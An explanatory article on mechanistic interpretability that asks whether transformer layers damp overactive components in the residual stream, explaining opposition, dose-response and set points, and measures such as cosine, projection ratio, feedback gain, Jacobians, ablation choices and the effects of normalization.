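# Do Transformers Damp Their Own Overactive Components?

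## What it would mean for a transformer to damp its own activity

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, which produce text by predicting one piece of it after another. Its internal parts communicate by adding numbers to a shared running total. A part can add too much, or add something that another part has already supplied, and nothing in the addition itself limits the total. If later parts of a trained network counteract such an excess, the network damps its own activity, roughly as a shock absorber damps a car's bouncing, with more resistance to a bigger push. Whether this happens is a question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. The answer matters in practice because researchers in that field learn what a part does by deleting it or turning it up. If the rest of the network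 reacts, the result mixes the part's effect with the reaction.

### How the parts add up

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a long list of numbers called an embedding (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model). The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and its value at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

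Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, mixes what their streams hold in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The other sublayer, the MLP or feed-forward sublayer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the activations of its neurons. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the sublayer's output is a sum with one term per neuron: the neuron's activation times a fixed output vector. With x for the stream as it enters a layer, the whole layer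 is two additions:

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "contribution" for x″ − x, the vector that a whole layer adds. A single head or neuron also makes a contribution, and the word "component" covers layers, heads and neurons.

The two lines leave out normalization, in which the model rescales the stream to a standard size before a sublayer reads it. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. Modern transformers normalize the input of each block rather than the output, as early ones did, so the sublayer works on a rescaled copy and the stream itself keeps its original scale.

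After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This produces the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token. Because the final stream is a sum, researchers can split a logit into one contribution per component if they treat the scale factor of the last normalization as fixed. For example, they might find that one head adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" and a later MLP subtracts 0.5.

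Researchers usually look for directions in this space rather than considering all 4,096 numbers at once. A direction is a fixed line along which the stream's position tracks some recognizable content, or feature, such as whether the text is in French. Projecting the stream onto the direction gives an amount of "French", so researchers can measure an excess. Two interventions change that amount. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or its output on unrelated text, which usually creates a shortfall of whatever the component supplied. Steering adds a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs, usually to create a surplus.

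Elhage and colleagues noted that information added to the residual stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it, so a surplus stays by default. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stream as accumulating "monotonically", which is too strong, since a layer can add a vector that points backwards. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector v halfway up the network changes the input to every later sublayer, and therefore what each one contributes. Those changes depend on the sublayer's non-linear function, on normalization and on what attention draws from other tokens. The final stream is the old one plus v plus all of those changes. Damping occurs when the changes add up to a negative amount along v. The architecture allows the total to be negative or positive, so only experiments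 on trained models can show whether damping happens.

*GHC* (2026) still describes the plain additive update as the backbone of modern language models, but some of the newest models carry several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) both describe such networks, with four streams in Qwen's case. In DeepSeek-V4, a learned matrix also mixes the streams at every layer, so content can move between streams even if no sublayer writes anything. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to these designs. Findings from GPT-2 or Llama may not carry over either.

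### A rumour under a blog post

The original version of the hypothesis is hearsay. In *Simple versus Short*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Murfet (2024) argued that a certain mathematical account of learning favours programs that recover from errors while they run, but wrote that it is not known whether training neural networks also favours them. Murfet gave one possible example from transformers, "backup heads", which are attention heads that take over when another head drops out, and asked readers for others.

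One reader replied with a claim they had heard, perhaps thirdhand, that if a sublayer outputs a vector o on input h, manually adding o to h makes the sublayer output less of o. The reader guessed that there might be a target amount of o that the residual stream should contain after the sublayer. The sublayer would then output less of o when its input already contained a lot of it.

The comment names no model, layer or experiment and gives no numbers, so it provides no evidence. It is still quite a good hypothesis, because its predictions are exact. Normally the stream leaves the sublayer as h + o. If an extra o were added to the input and the sublayer did not react, the stream would leave as h + 2o. If the sublayer halved its output, the stream would leave as h + 1.5o, and if the output fell to zero, it would leave as h + o, as it would without the added o. The commenter did not say how far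 the output fell. This matters because a slight drop could have many causes, while an exact return to h + o would be hard to explain without something like a target.

In the rumoured version, a sublayer reacts to a copy of its own output. In a more general version, one component writes and a different, later one reacts. Either way, the component that reads the excess changes what it writes in a way that lowers the total.

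### Opposition, dose-response and set point

"The network damps its activity" can mean at least three things. The weakest is opposition, in which later components write against what earlier ones wrote. A stronger claim is dose-response, in which later components oppose earlier ones more strongly when the excess is larger. The strongest is a set point, a target amount to which the network returns whether a disturbance has left it with too much or too little.

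Suppose an early layer normally writes 10 units along the direction for French, and a later layer normally reduces this to 7. At least three quite different mechanisms in the later layer could produce this reduction, and observing the model on ordinary text isn't enough to tell them apart. To do that, an experimenter has to force the early layer to write 0 or 20 units and measure how much remains after the later layer.

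| Early layer writes | Left if the later layer always subtracts 3 | Left if it erases 30% of what it finds | Left if it restores a target of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 17 | 14 | 7 |

The layer that always subtracts 3 shows opposition without dose-response, because adding 10 surplus units to its input also adds 10 to the result. This could easily happen in a real network if both layers respond to the same cue in the text, one by adding to a "French" signal and the other by subtracting from it, without the later layer reading the earlier one's output. Their contributions would point in opposite directions whenever the text is French, but increasing the earlier layer's output would not change the later layer's.

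Erasing 30 per cent produces a dose-response, since the subtraction grows from 3 to 6 as the amount doubles. But this kind of erasure doesn't distinguish a normal amount from an excessive one. A layer might erase this way to free up room in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some neurons and heads do "memory management", reading in old information and writing out its negative. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* describes a "clean-up node" that clears a direction so that later parts of the model can reuse it. An eraser like that would damp any excess an experimenter added, but it would also remove the same proportion of an ordinary amount.

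Only the last column has a set point. There the later layer writes −13 when the input is 20 and +7 when it is 0, and the +7 is the more informative result. Disturbances in both directions can shrink without a target. The eraser removes 30 per cent of everything, so inputs of 0 and 10 give results only 7 apart. To show a target other than zero, an experimenter has to find the network raising values below the target as well as lowering values above it. The correction can be partial. A layer that moved values halfway to 7 would turn 20 into 13.5 and 0 into 3.5, which would still count as movement towards a target.

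Engineers have built this behaviour into a different part of some recent models. Three quarters of the layers in the Qwen design replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory called Gated DeltaNet. For each new token, the memory looks up the value already stored under that token's key, subtracts it from the new value, and adds a fraction of the difference to what is stored. With a new value of 7 and a fraction of one half, a stored 20 becomes 13.5 and a stored 0 becomes 3.5, ignoring a separate decay that fades old contents. But this memory carries information between tokens within a layer and is separate from the residual stream. No part of the standard transformer design compares the amount of some content in the stream with a desired amount, so if the stream has set points, training must have put them there.

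The sublayer in the rumour fits the table a little awkwardly, because it writes less of o when it finds more, but never writes against o. In the strongest version of the story, it would write 10 when it finds none and 0 when it finds 10, and neither number is negative. So a dose-response can exist even when no component opposes another in ordinary running, and a search for components that write opposite vectors would miss it. Identifying damping requires measuring how the output changes when the input changes, whatever the output's initial sign.

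### Rescaling, repair and second thoughts

Normalization can reduce how much of a layer's contribution later layers receive without damping it. The stream of a modern transformer tends to grow with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution. If a contribution has length 10 and the stream grows from length 100 to 200, the contribution falls from a tenth of the stream's length to a twentieth. Later sublayers read a normalized copy of the stream, so they receive half as much of the contribution, although all 10 units are still in the stream and no component has subtracted anything. Normalization divides the whole stream by one factor, whereas damping acts along the direction that is in excess.

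Dilution may even make damping less necessary. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports that the norm of GPT2-XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. The post's favoured explanation is that LayerNorm makes it hard to cancel an existing feature but easy to overshadow it by writing new features slightly larger. If that is right, a network can easily make old content matter less without locating and subtracting it.

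Self-repair occurs when researchers ablate a component and later components make up part of the loss. It is a response to a shortfall, whereas damping is a response to a surplus. A set point would produce both, so evidence for self-repair can look like evidence for damping, but either can occur alone. A backup head that stays inactive until the main head fails would repair the loss of that head but do nothing if the main head's output doubled. The eraser in the table damps without repairing. Removing the early layer's 10 units lowers the final amount by only 7, because the later layer no longer has anything to erase. This looks like a repair of 3 units, even though the later layer has added nothing.

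A chatbot may also write that the capital of Australia is Sydney and correct this to Canberra a sentence later. It can do this because the wrong word becomes part of its input and affects later predictions. Damping would happen earlier, during the single pass through the layers that produces one token. A model could damp an excess so well that no odd word appeared, or leave it undamped and still correct the resulting error in the next sentence. A transcript alone therefore cannot show whether damping took place, and an experimenter has to measure the residual stream.

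## How damping is measured

Nearly every measure of damping starts from the dot product, written ⟨a, b⟩, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. It is positive if the vectors point broadly the same way, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they point broadly opposite ways. The length of a vector, ‖a‖, is the square root of ⟨a, a⟩. The measures differ in which vectors they compare and what they divide by, and these choices determine whether a result can be evidence for opposition, dose-response or a set point.

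### Comparing what two components write

The simplest measure needs no intervention. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, record what two components write at the same token, and compute the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Patrawala and colleagues averaged it over about 100,000 tokens for every pair of layers and counted a correction wherever two neighbouring layers had a cosine below −0.1.

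A consistently negative cosine is good evidence that two layers oppose each other, but it doesn't show that one caused the other's output, because both may be responding to the same cue in the text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) excludes that case by defining erasure as requiring a causal link between the two components.

Cosine also doesn't measure magnitude, so the same cosine can correspond to different amounts of damping. Suppose an early layer writes a vector of length 10 and a later layer writes one with a cosine of −0.2 to it. The later vector removes 0.2 of the 10 units if its length is 1, 2 units if its length is 10, and all 10 if its length is 50.

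Whether a cosine of −0.1 is large depends on the number of dimensions. For two independent random vectors in d dimensions, the cosine averages 0 and has variance 1/d. If one vector is taken as a coordinate axis and the other is scaled to length 1, the cosine is one of the second vector's d coordinates. The squares of those coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero.

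That overstates the case, because real contributions don't fill the space. Patrawala and colleagues found that 500 to 800 dimensions hold 80 per cent of the variance in a layer's contributions. For a fairer baseline, they paired one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. The standard deviation across these pairs was 0.033, about what random vectors would give in 940 dimensions, so the cutoff of −0.1 is only about three standard deviations from the mean. If the baseline is roughly bell-shaped, about one pair in 600 would fall below the cutoff by chance. The share of pairs below the cutoff is therefore much stronger evidence of damping than a single negative value.

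Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, use a measure that keeps the magnitude, the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / ‖b‖²

The ratio gives the proportion of b that is present in a. A value of 1 means a contains b at full strength, and −1 means a contains the exact negative of b. If b is the early layer's vector, the three later vectors above have ratios of −0.02, −0.2 and −1.

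Projecting the residual stream onto an earlier component's output, and dividing by the size of that output, shows how much of it remains at each depth. Janiak and colleagues measured this ratio for a first-layer attention head in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. The ratio rose to about 1 when the head added its output to the stream, and had dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer. They then repeated the run with the first head's output removed from the input that the suspected erasing heads copy content from, but left in the stream itself. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal depended on the erasing heads receiving the first head's output.

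The second run is necessary because the ratio counts everything that lies along b, whichever component wrote it. If an unrelated component also writes along b, the ratio changes even though nothing has reacted to the original head.

### Feedback gain

A more direct way to measure a reaction is to change the input and see how the output changes. Let h be the stream that a component reads and L(h) the vector it writes. The experimenter adds a vector v to h, runs the component again, and computes the feedback gain:

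g(v) = ⟨L(h + v) − L(h), v⟩ / ‖v‖²

The gain g is the projection of the change in output onto the added vector, divided by that vector's length. The share of the excess that remains is 1 + g, so all of it remains at a gain of 0 and none at −1. Between −1 and −2, the component overshoots, leaving an excess of the opposite sign that is smaller than the original. Below −2, the reversed excess is larger than the original. Any positive gain amplifies the excess.

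Suppose the sublayer in the rumour normally writes a vector of length 2 along o. When the experimenter adds another 2 along o to its input, it writes 1.2 instead. The output has changed by −0.8 for an added 2, so the gain is −0.4. The drop offsets 0.8 of the 2 surplus units, leaving 1.2, or 60 per cent. The cosine would not reveal this, because it is +1 in both runs.

The gain distinguishes constant opposition from opposition that grows with the amount present (dose-response). A layer that always subtracts 3 units has a gain of 0, while one that removes 30 per cent of the amount has a gain of −0.3. But the gain can't identify a set point. A layer that removes half of the amount and a layer that moves it halfway to a target of 7 both have a gain of −0.5, because their outputs differ only by a constant 3.5 units. Telling them apart requires finding the amount at which each layer switches from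 adding to subtracting, which is 0 for the first and 7 for the second.

Rushing and Nanda ran a test close to the rumoured one. They added an attention head's output back into the stream that the head reads, and checked whether the head's direct effect on the next token's logit rose or fell. They call heads whose effect falls "self-repressing". They measured the reaction along one token's logit rather than along the head's whole output, so their test gives the reaction's sign but not g.

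### Small disturbances and the Jacobian

Two runs give the gain for one vector. For small vectors, a single matrix gives it for all of them. The Jacobian J of a layer is a table of slopes: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. For small v,

L(h + v) ≈ L(h) + Jv

and therefore

g(v) ≈ vᵀJv / ‖v‖²

where vᵀ is v written as a row. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, J̄ = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, K = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The antisymmetric part adds nothing to the gain. The product vᵀKv is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, vᵀKᵀv. But Kᵀ = −K, so the number also equals its own negative and must be 0. That leaves

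g(v) ≈ vᵀJ̄v / ‖v‖²

A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. The factor for each one is its eigenvalue, λ. If v has an amount cᵢ along the i-th eigenvector, then

g(v) ≈ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …) / (c₁² + c₂² + …)

The gain is thus a weighted average of the eigenvalues. If v lies along one eigenvector, the gain equals that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so directions with negative eigenvalues are damped, and an eigenvalue of −1 means full cancellation. Patrawala and colleagues applied a version of this argument to Llama 3.1 8B and found strongly negative eigenvalues alongside positive ones.

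Because the gain is an average, it can be 0 even when the layer changes v substantially. For example, if a third of v's squared length lies along a direction with eigenvalue −1 and the other two thirds along one with eigenvalue 0.5, the gain is 0, but the layer has removed the first part of v and enlarged the second by half. Researchers also have to check whether the matrix is the derivative of only what the layer adds, as J is, or of the layer's whole output, including the stream that passes straight through. In the second case, every eigenvalue is 1 higher, so "no reaction" is 1 instead of 0.

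The more serious limit is that an eigenvalue of J̄ gives only the response along v, which may be a small part of the whole. Patrawala and colleagues' informal explanation of their method treats the layer's reaction as λv. That holds only if v is an eigenvector of J, and an eigenvector of J̄ usually isn't one. Suppose a two-dimensional layer's Jacobian has rows (−0.5, −1) and (1, −0.5). Its symmetric part is −0.5 times the identity matrix, so every direction has a gain of −0.5 and the layer seems to damp everything. But if v is (1, 0), the layer adds (−0.5, 1) and the disturbance becomes (0.5, 1). The amount along v has halved, while the total length has grown from 1 to 1.12. A second identical layer turns this into (−0.75, 1), so the amount along v is −0.75, not the 0.25 predicted by multiplying the two gains.

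The derivation also holds only when v is small. Patrawala and colleagues compared the Jacobian's prediction with the real change in output and found an error of about 5 per cent when the disturbance was less than a tenth of the previous layer's contribution. Steering vectors are often much larger than that, in which case the experimenter has to go back to paired runs at several sizes. Testing both v and −v helps. The two have the same gain within the linear range, so a difference between them indicates a non-linear response, such as a backup component that responds to a shortfall but not to a surplus.

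### Following a disturbance through the layers

Damping could also be the work of many layers, each doing a little. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to the stream of Llama 3.1 8B and tracked them with

projₗ = ⟨rₗ(injected) − rₗ(baseline), v⟩ / ‖v‖

where rₗ is the residual stream after layer l, with and without the injection. The curve starts at the length of the injected vector. If it stays flat, later layers are leaving the excess alone, and if it falls towards zero they are removing it from that direction.

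Weak damping compounds quickly across layers. If each layer has a gain of −0.2, 80 per cent of the excess remains after one layer, 64 per cent after two, and 0.8¹⁰, about 11 per cent, after ten. This assumes that anything the layers write perpendicular to v stays perpendicular, but the two-dimensional example shows that it may not. One layer with a gain of −0.89 followed by nine that do nothing would also leave 11 per cent, so the end of the curve alone doesn't show how the damping is spread across layers.

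Hahami and colleagues also tracked the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed streams, where a return towards 1 is supposed to indicate recovery. On its own, such a return would be weak evidence, because the stream grows with depth. If the stream has length 10 and the injection adds 6 units at right angles, the cosine is 0.86. If the stream later grows to 40 and all 6 units remain, the cosine is 0.99, even though no layer has subtracted anything.

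A falling projection is also ambiguous, because the network may have moved the content, such as "French", to a different direction in deeper layers. Measuring the length of the whole difference between the two runs helps, since it includes whatever has turned away from v. Probes, small models trained to read some content from the stream at each layer, can also help. *Subliminal Clocks* uses them on diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly cleaning up a noisy draft.

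*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) compares probe readings from steered and unsteered runs at each layer, so content that has changed direction still counts if that layer's probe can detect it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) instead rotates one part of the stream and measures its angle to the original, both at the point of intervention and near the output. It then compares the two angles, which, like cosines, ignore length.

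### Self-repair in logits

Experiments that remove a component usually score the result in logits. The direct effect (DE) of a head is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. Rushing and Nanda define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If nothing else in the model reacted, the two would be equal. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it brings that to about 0 but lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage: later components worked worse without the head.

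To find out where the 0.3 comes from, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) add up the changes in direct effect across all later attention and MLP layers, and call the sum the compensatory effect. Both measures cover only effects on the logit of one token, so a later layer could restore a lost feature without either measure detecting it. Expressing self-repair as a fraction of the direct effect is also risky, because the fraction becomes very large when the direct effect is close to zero. Rushing and Nanda therefore concentrated on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

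The score also can't distinguish an eraser from a backup. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, an early part writes x, which normally equals some input u. A later eraser always adds −x, whereas a later backup adds nothing when x equals u and adds u otherwise. Setting x to 0 raises the later part's contribution by u in both cases, from −u to 0 for the eraser and from 0 to u for the backup, so researchers also have to look at that contribution in the intact run.

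Sometimes no component has reacted at all. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · ΔDE

where s and s′ are the numbers by which the final normalization divides the stream before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15 and removing the head shrinks the stream slightly, so that s/s′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, which makes a total of −0.21. That is almost exactly the example above, with its 0.3 logits of "repair", produced by a 2 per cent change in scale.

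### What to put in a component's place

Zero, mean and resample ablation (the last uses the component's output on another text) can give different results for the same component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model, even though it looks like the natural way to switch a component off. Mean and resample ablation delete less. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they remove information that varies across the texts and preserve what is constant.

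If a head writes between 9 and 11 units along some direction on every text, zero ablation removes about 10 units, while mean ablation changes the amount by at most 1. Later layers could respond strongly to zero ablation and barely at all to mean ablation, so two researchers using different methods could reach opposite conclusions about damping for the same head.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's predictions. Deletion removes information about the text, while spoofing inserts false information, so that later parts of the model process the text as if it were a different one or receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. To estimate the spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that least damaged the predictions. A constant carries no information about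 the text, so any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing. They tested this in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the typical component, the best constant did only a fraction of the damage that the standard methods did.

Rushing and Nanda compared how the methods affected the final normalization, using one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced randomly chosen neurons in the attention heads of four models and measured how often the models still predicted correctly. Before any replacement, the mid-sized model Mistral 7B predicted correctly 60.1 per cent of the time.

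| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (GPT-2 small) | Tokens on which the final scale factor shrank (Pythia-160M head) | Accuracy with half the attention neurons replaced (Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 100% | 48.0% |
| Mean | 33.0% | 98.75% | 49.7% |
| Output on another text | 17.7% | 90.66% | 17.9–27.0% |

No method is consistently best. Resampling disturbs the scale least often, yet it harmed Mistral by far the most. This is probably partly because Pochinkov and colleagues replaced thousands of neurons at once, with values from random characters, random tokens or generated text, whereas Rushing and Nanda replaced one head's output with its output on ordinary text. Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially between prompts. A claim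 of self-repair is better supported if it holds under more than one kind of replacement.

### Control vectors of equal length

A gain of −0.2 along a "French" vector is not evidence of a special response to French if a random vector of the same length also has a gain of −0.2, because the layer may then be shrinking disturbances in general. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly over the eigenvectors on average, so its expected gain is the average of the eigenvalues of J̄. If most of them are negative, the layer may well damp almost anything an experimenter adds. Hahami and colleagues track concept vectors without this comparison, so their recovery analysis can show that the projection falls but not that the fall is specific to concepts.

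The control has to match in length because larger disturbances provoke different responses, and because adding a vector usually lengthens the stream, which changes the normalization. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid the second problem by rotating the stream instead of adding to it:

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · u

Here a is the original stream, α is the angle of rotation, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to a that points towards the chosen direction. The rotation doesn't change the stream's length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) gives a reason to separate changes of angle from changes of length. In Pythia-410M, restoring the original attention outputs undid 28.4 per cent of the damage from a change of angle and 15.2 per cent of the damage from a change of length.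 Restoring the normalization undid 13.7 per cent of the damage from a change of angle and 29.9 per cent of the damage from a change of length.

Matching the length isn't quite enough, because real contributions occupy only a fraction of the available dimensions. A vector drawn evenly from all directions lies mostly where the model rarely writes, and later layers may treat it differently for that reason alone. For their strictest control, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take 30 random pairs of texts, subtract one text's activations from the other's in each pair, and average the differences. They build their concept vectors in the same way, except that the paired texts differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Any difference in the network's response must then come from the concept. They measure the total distance the stream has moved by the second-to-last layer, which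 shows how much a disturbance matters downstream but not how much of it remains along the original direction.

Even a well-matched vector can push the network into states that no text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common kinds of intervention and found that they moved activations further from natural ones than two natural samples are from each other. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that estimates from swapping activations include interaction effects, which grow as the substitute gets further from the original. If the amount of "French" ranges from 0 to 12 on ordinary text, raising it from 7 to 10 tests a response that training could have shaped, while raising it to 70 may only show how the network fails.

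## What normalization and softmax do to an overly strong component

Two operations in the standard transformer design limit the influence of an overly strong component, even if the model hasn't learned to correct for it. Normalization divides the residual stream by its own size, and the softmax inside each attention head divides each token's weight by the sum of the weights. When one component or weight grows, the total grows too, so the others' shares shrink. Neither operation removes any of the excess from the residual stream.

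### What a sublayer reads

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean is dispensable. For a stream x with d coordinates, and leaving out the learned scales, the sublayer reads

y = √d · x / ‖x‖

Doubling the whole stream doubles both x and ‖x‖, so y stays the same. For small changes to single coordinates, Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, gives the derivative

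∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (√d / ‖x‖) · (δᵢⱼ − yᵢyⱼ/d)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term is the direct effect of changing a coordinate, and the second comes from the change in ‖x‖. To get the effect of adding a small vector v, let u = x/‖x‖ be the direction in which the stream points. Then yᵢyⱼ/d = uᵢuⱼ, and

Δy ≈ (√d / ‖x‖) · (v − ⟨u, v⟩u)

The bracket contains v minus its part along the stream. If v points exactly along the stream, the bracket is zero, so the sublayer gets the same input as before and cannot respond to v. If v is perpendicular to the stream, the bracket equals v.

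Larger changes need the full formula. Suppose the stream has 4 units along the direction for French and 3 units along a perpendicular direction for past tense. Its length is 5, so after normalization a sublayer receives 0.80 of French and 0.60 of past tense, ignoring the factor √d. The table shows what happens as the amount of French increases.

| Amount of French | Length of stream | Reading of French | Reading of past tense |
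|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 8.54 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 16.28 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 40.11 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The first 4 units of French produce a reading of 0.80, and the next 4 add only 0.14. Stollenwerk simulated the same effect with 100 random coordinates, increasing the largest in nine steps. Its normalized value levelled off, while the other coordinates' values shrank by a common factor at each step.

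Normalization caps the influence of a strong component, but it also lowers the reading for past tense by 41 per cent, even though nothing was wrong with the past-tense component.

An excess also weakens the effect of later layers' updates. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a sublayer writes similar updates to streams with similar directions but different lengths, and that the same update turns a short stream much more than a long one. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a stream of length 5 by 11 degrees, but turns one of length 8.54 by only 7. A fixed-size correction from a later layer would therefore turn the stream less when the excess was larger.

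Early transformers used a post-norm layout, which normalizes the stream itself, so an overly strong component shrinks along with everything else in the stream. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that post-norm keeps the stream's scale under control, but that its gradients, the signals that adjust the weights during training, can vanish or explode in deep networks.

### Damping that isn't there, and damping that gets harder

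Normalization can give a sublayer a negative feedback gain even if the sublayer never reads the excess. Suppose a sublayer writes French in proportion to its reading of past tense and does not respond to French in its input. At a reading of 0.60, it writes 4 units. An experimenter adds a copy of that output to the input, raising French from 4 to 8. Normalization then lowers the past-tense reading to 0.35, so the sublayer writes only 2.3 units. The gain is (2.3 − 4)/4, or about −0.4.

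This is what the rumour about sublayers predicted, but it involves no target and no detection of French. The experimenter could test for this effect by adding an unrelated perpendicular vector that stretches the stream to the same length, 8.54. If the sublayer's French output falls just as much, normalization is responsible. The experimenter could also hold the normalization factor at its original value in the second run. The self-repressing heads that Rushing and Nanda found need the same checks, because the added output passes through normalization before the head reads it. Rushing and Nanda also found heads whose direct effect rises when they add the output, which a uniform shrinking of the head's output would not produce.

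Normalization also makes real damping harder. Suppose a layer subtracts 1.5 times its normalized reading of French. When the input contains 4 units of French, the reading is 0.80, so the layer subtracts 1.2 units, or 30 per cent. At 8 units the reading is 0.94, so it subtracts 1.4 units, or only 18 per cent. It can never subtract more than 1.5 units, however much French there is. Its gain between 4 and 8 units is −0.05, whereas a layer that erased 30 per cent by reading the raw stream would have a gain of −0.3. To erase a constant share, the layer would need a suitable non-linear response or some other information about the stream's length.

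### Overshadowing instead of erasing

The residual stream may grow because its contents are hard to erase, as the researchers who measured the growth in GPT2-XL suggested. If 4 units of French sit in a stream of length 5, or 8 units in a stream of length 10, a sublayer reads 0.80 after normalization. Exact cancellation requires writing −4 in the first case and −8 in the second, so the sublayer can't determine the right amount from that reading alone.

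Overshadowing can shrink a component's share of the residual stream without a correction matched to the size of the excess. If each layer writes slightly larger vectors than the one before, the share of the stream's length held by content that no layer renews shrinks. At GPT2-XL's growth rate of 4.5 per cent per layer, that share falls to half its original value after about 16 layers and to about a fifth after 36.

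This fading doesn't depend on the size of an excess. A contribution of 40 units fades at the same rate as one of 4, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one. When the same researchers fed random normalized vectors into GPT2-XL's MLP sublayers, the outputs still grew with depth, and in layers 30 to 43 they grew at the observed rate. The weights that write the attention outputs also grew with depth at roughly the observed rate. So at least part of the growth comes from the weights and happens regardless of what the stream contains.

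It is less certain whether models grow their streams *because* cancelling is hard. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) says this discourages later layers from growing their weights to keep up with the stream. Growth that persists despite the penalty presumably has some benefit. An experiment in *SiameseNorm* is consistent with that. Enlarging the starting embedding from a size of about 2 to about 45 flattened the growth in the early layers and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4. But the larger embedding also made the first layers' outputs small by comparison, which could explain the higher perplexity by itself.

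Sublayers can partly cancel what is already in the residual stream, and in some models they must, because the stream's norm shrinks over a stretch of layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that layers tend to erase existing features up to about the middle of the network and strengthen them afterwards.

### Large values that turn the rest down

Some trained models appear to use this side effect of normalization. After dividing, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a model in which most of these scales were close to 1, but the one for coordinate 304 fell as low as 0.004. That coordinate held an unusually large value at nearly every token. The large value therefore contributes fully to the divisor, which shrinks all the other coordinates, but the small scale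 then nearly removes it from the sublayer's input.

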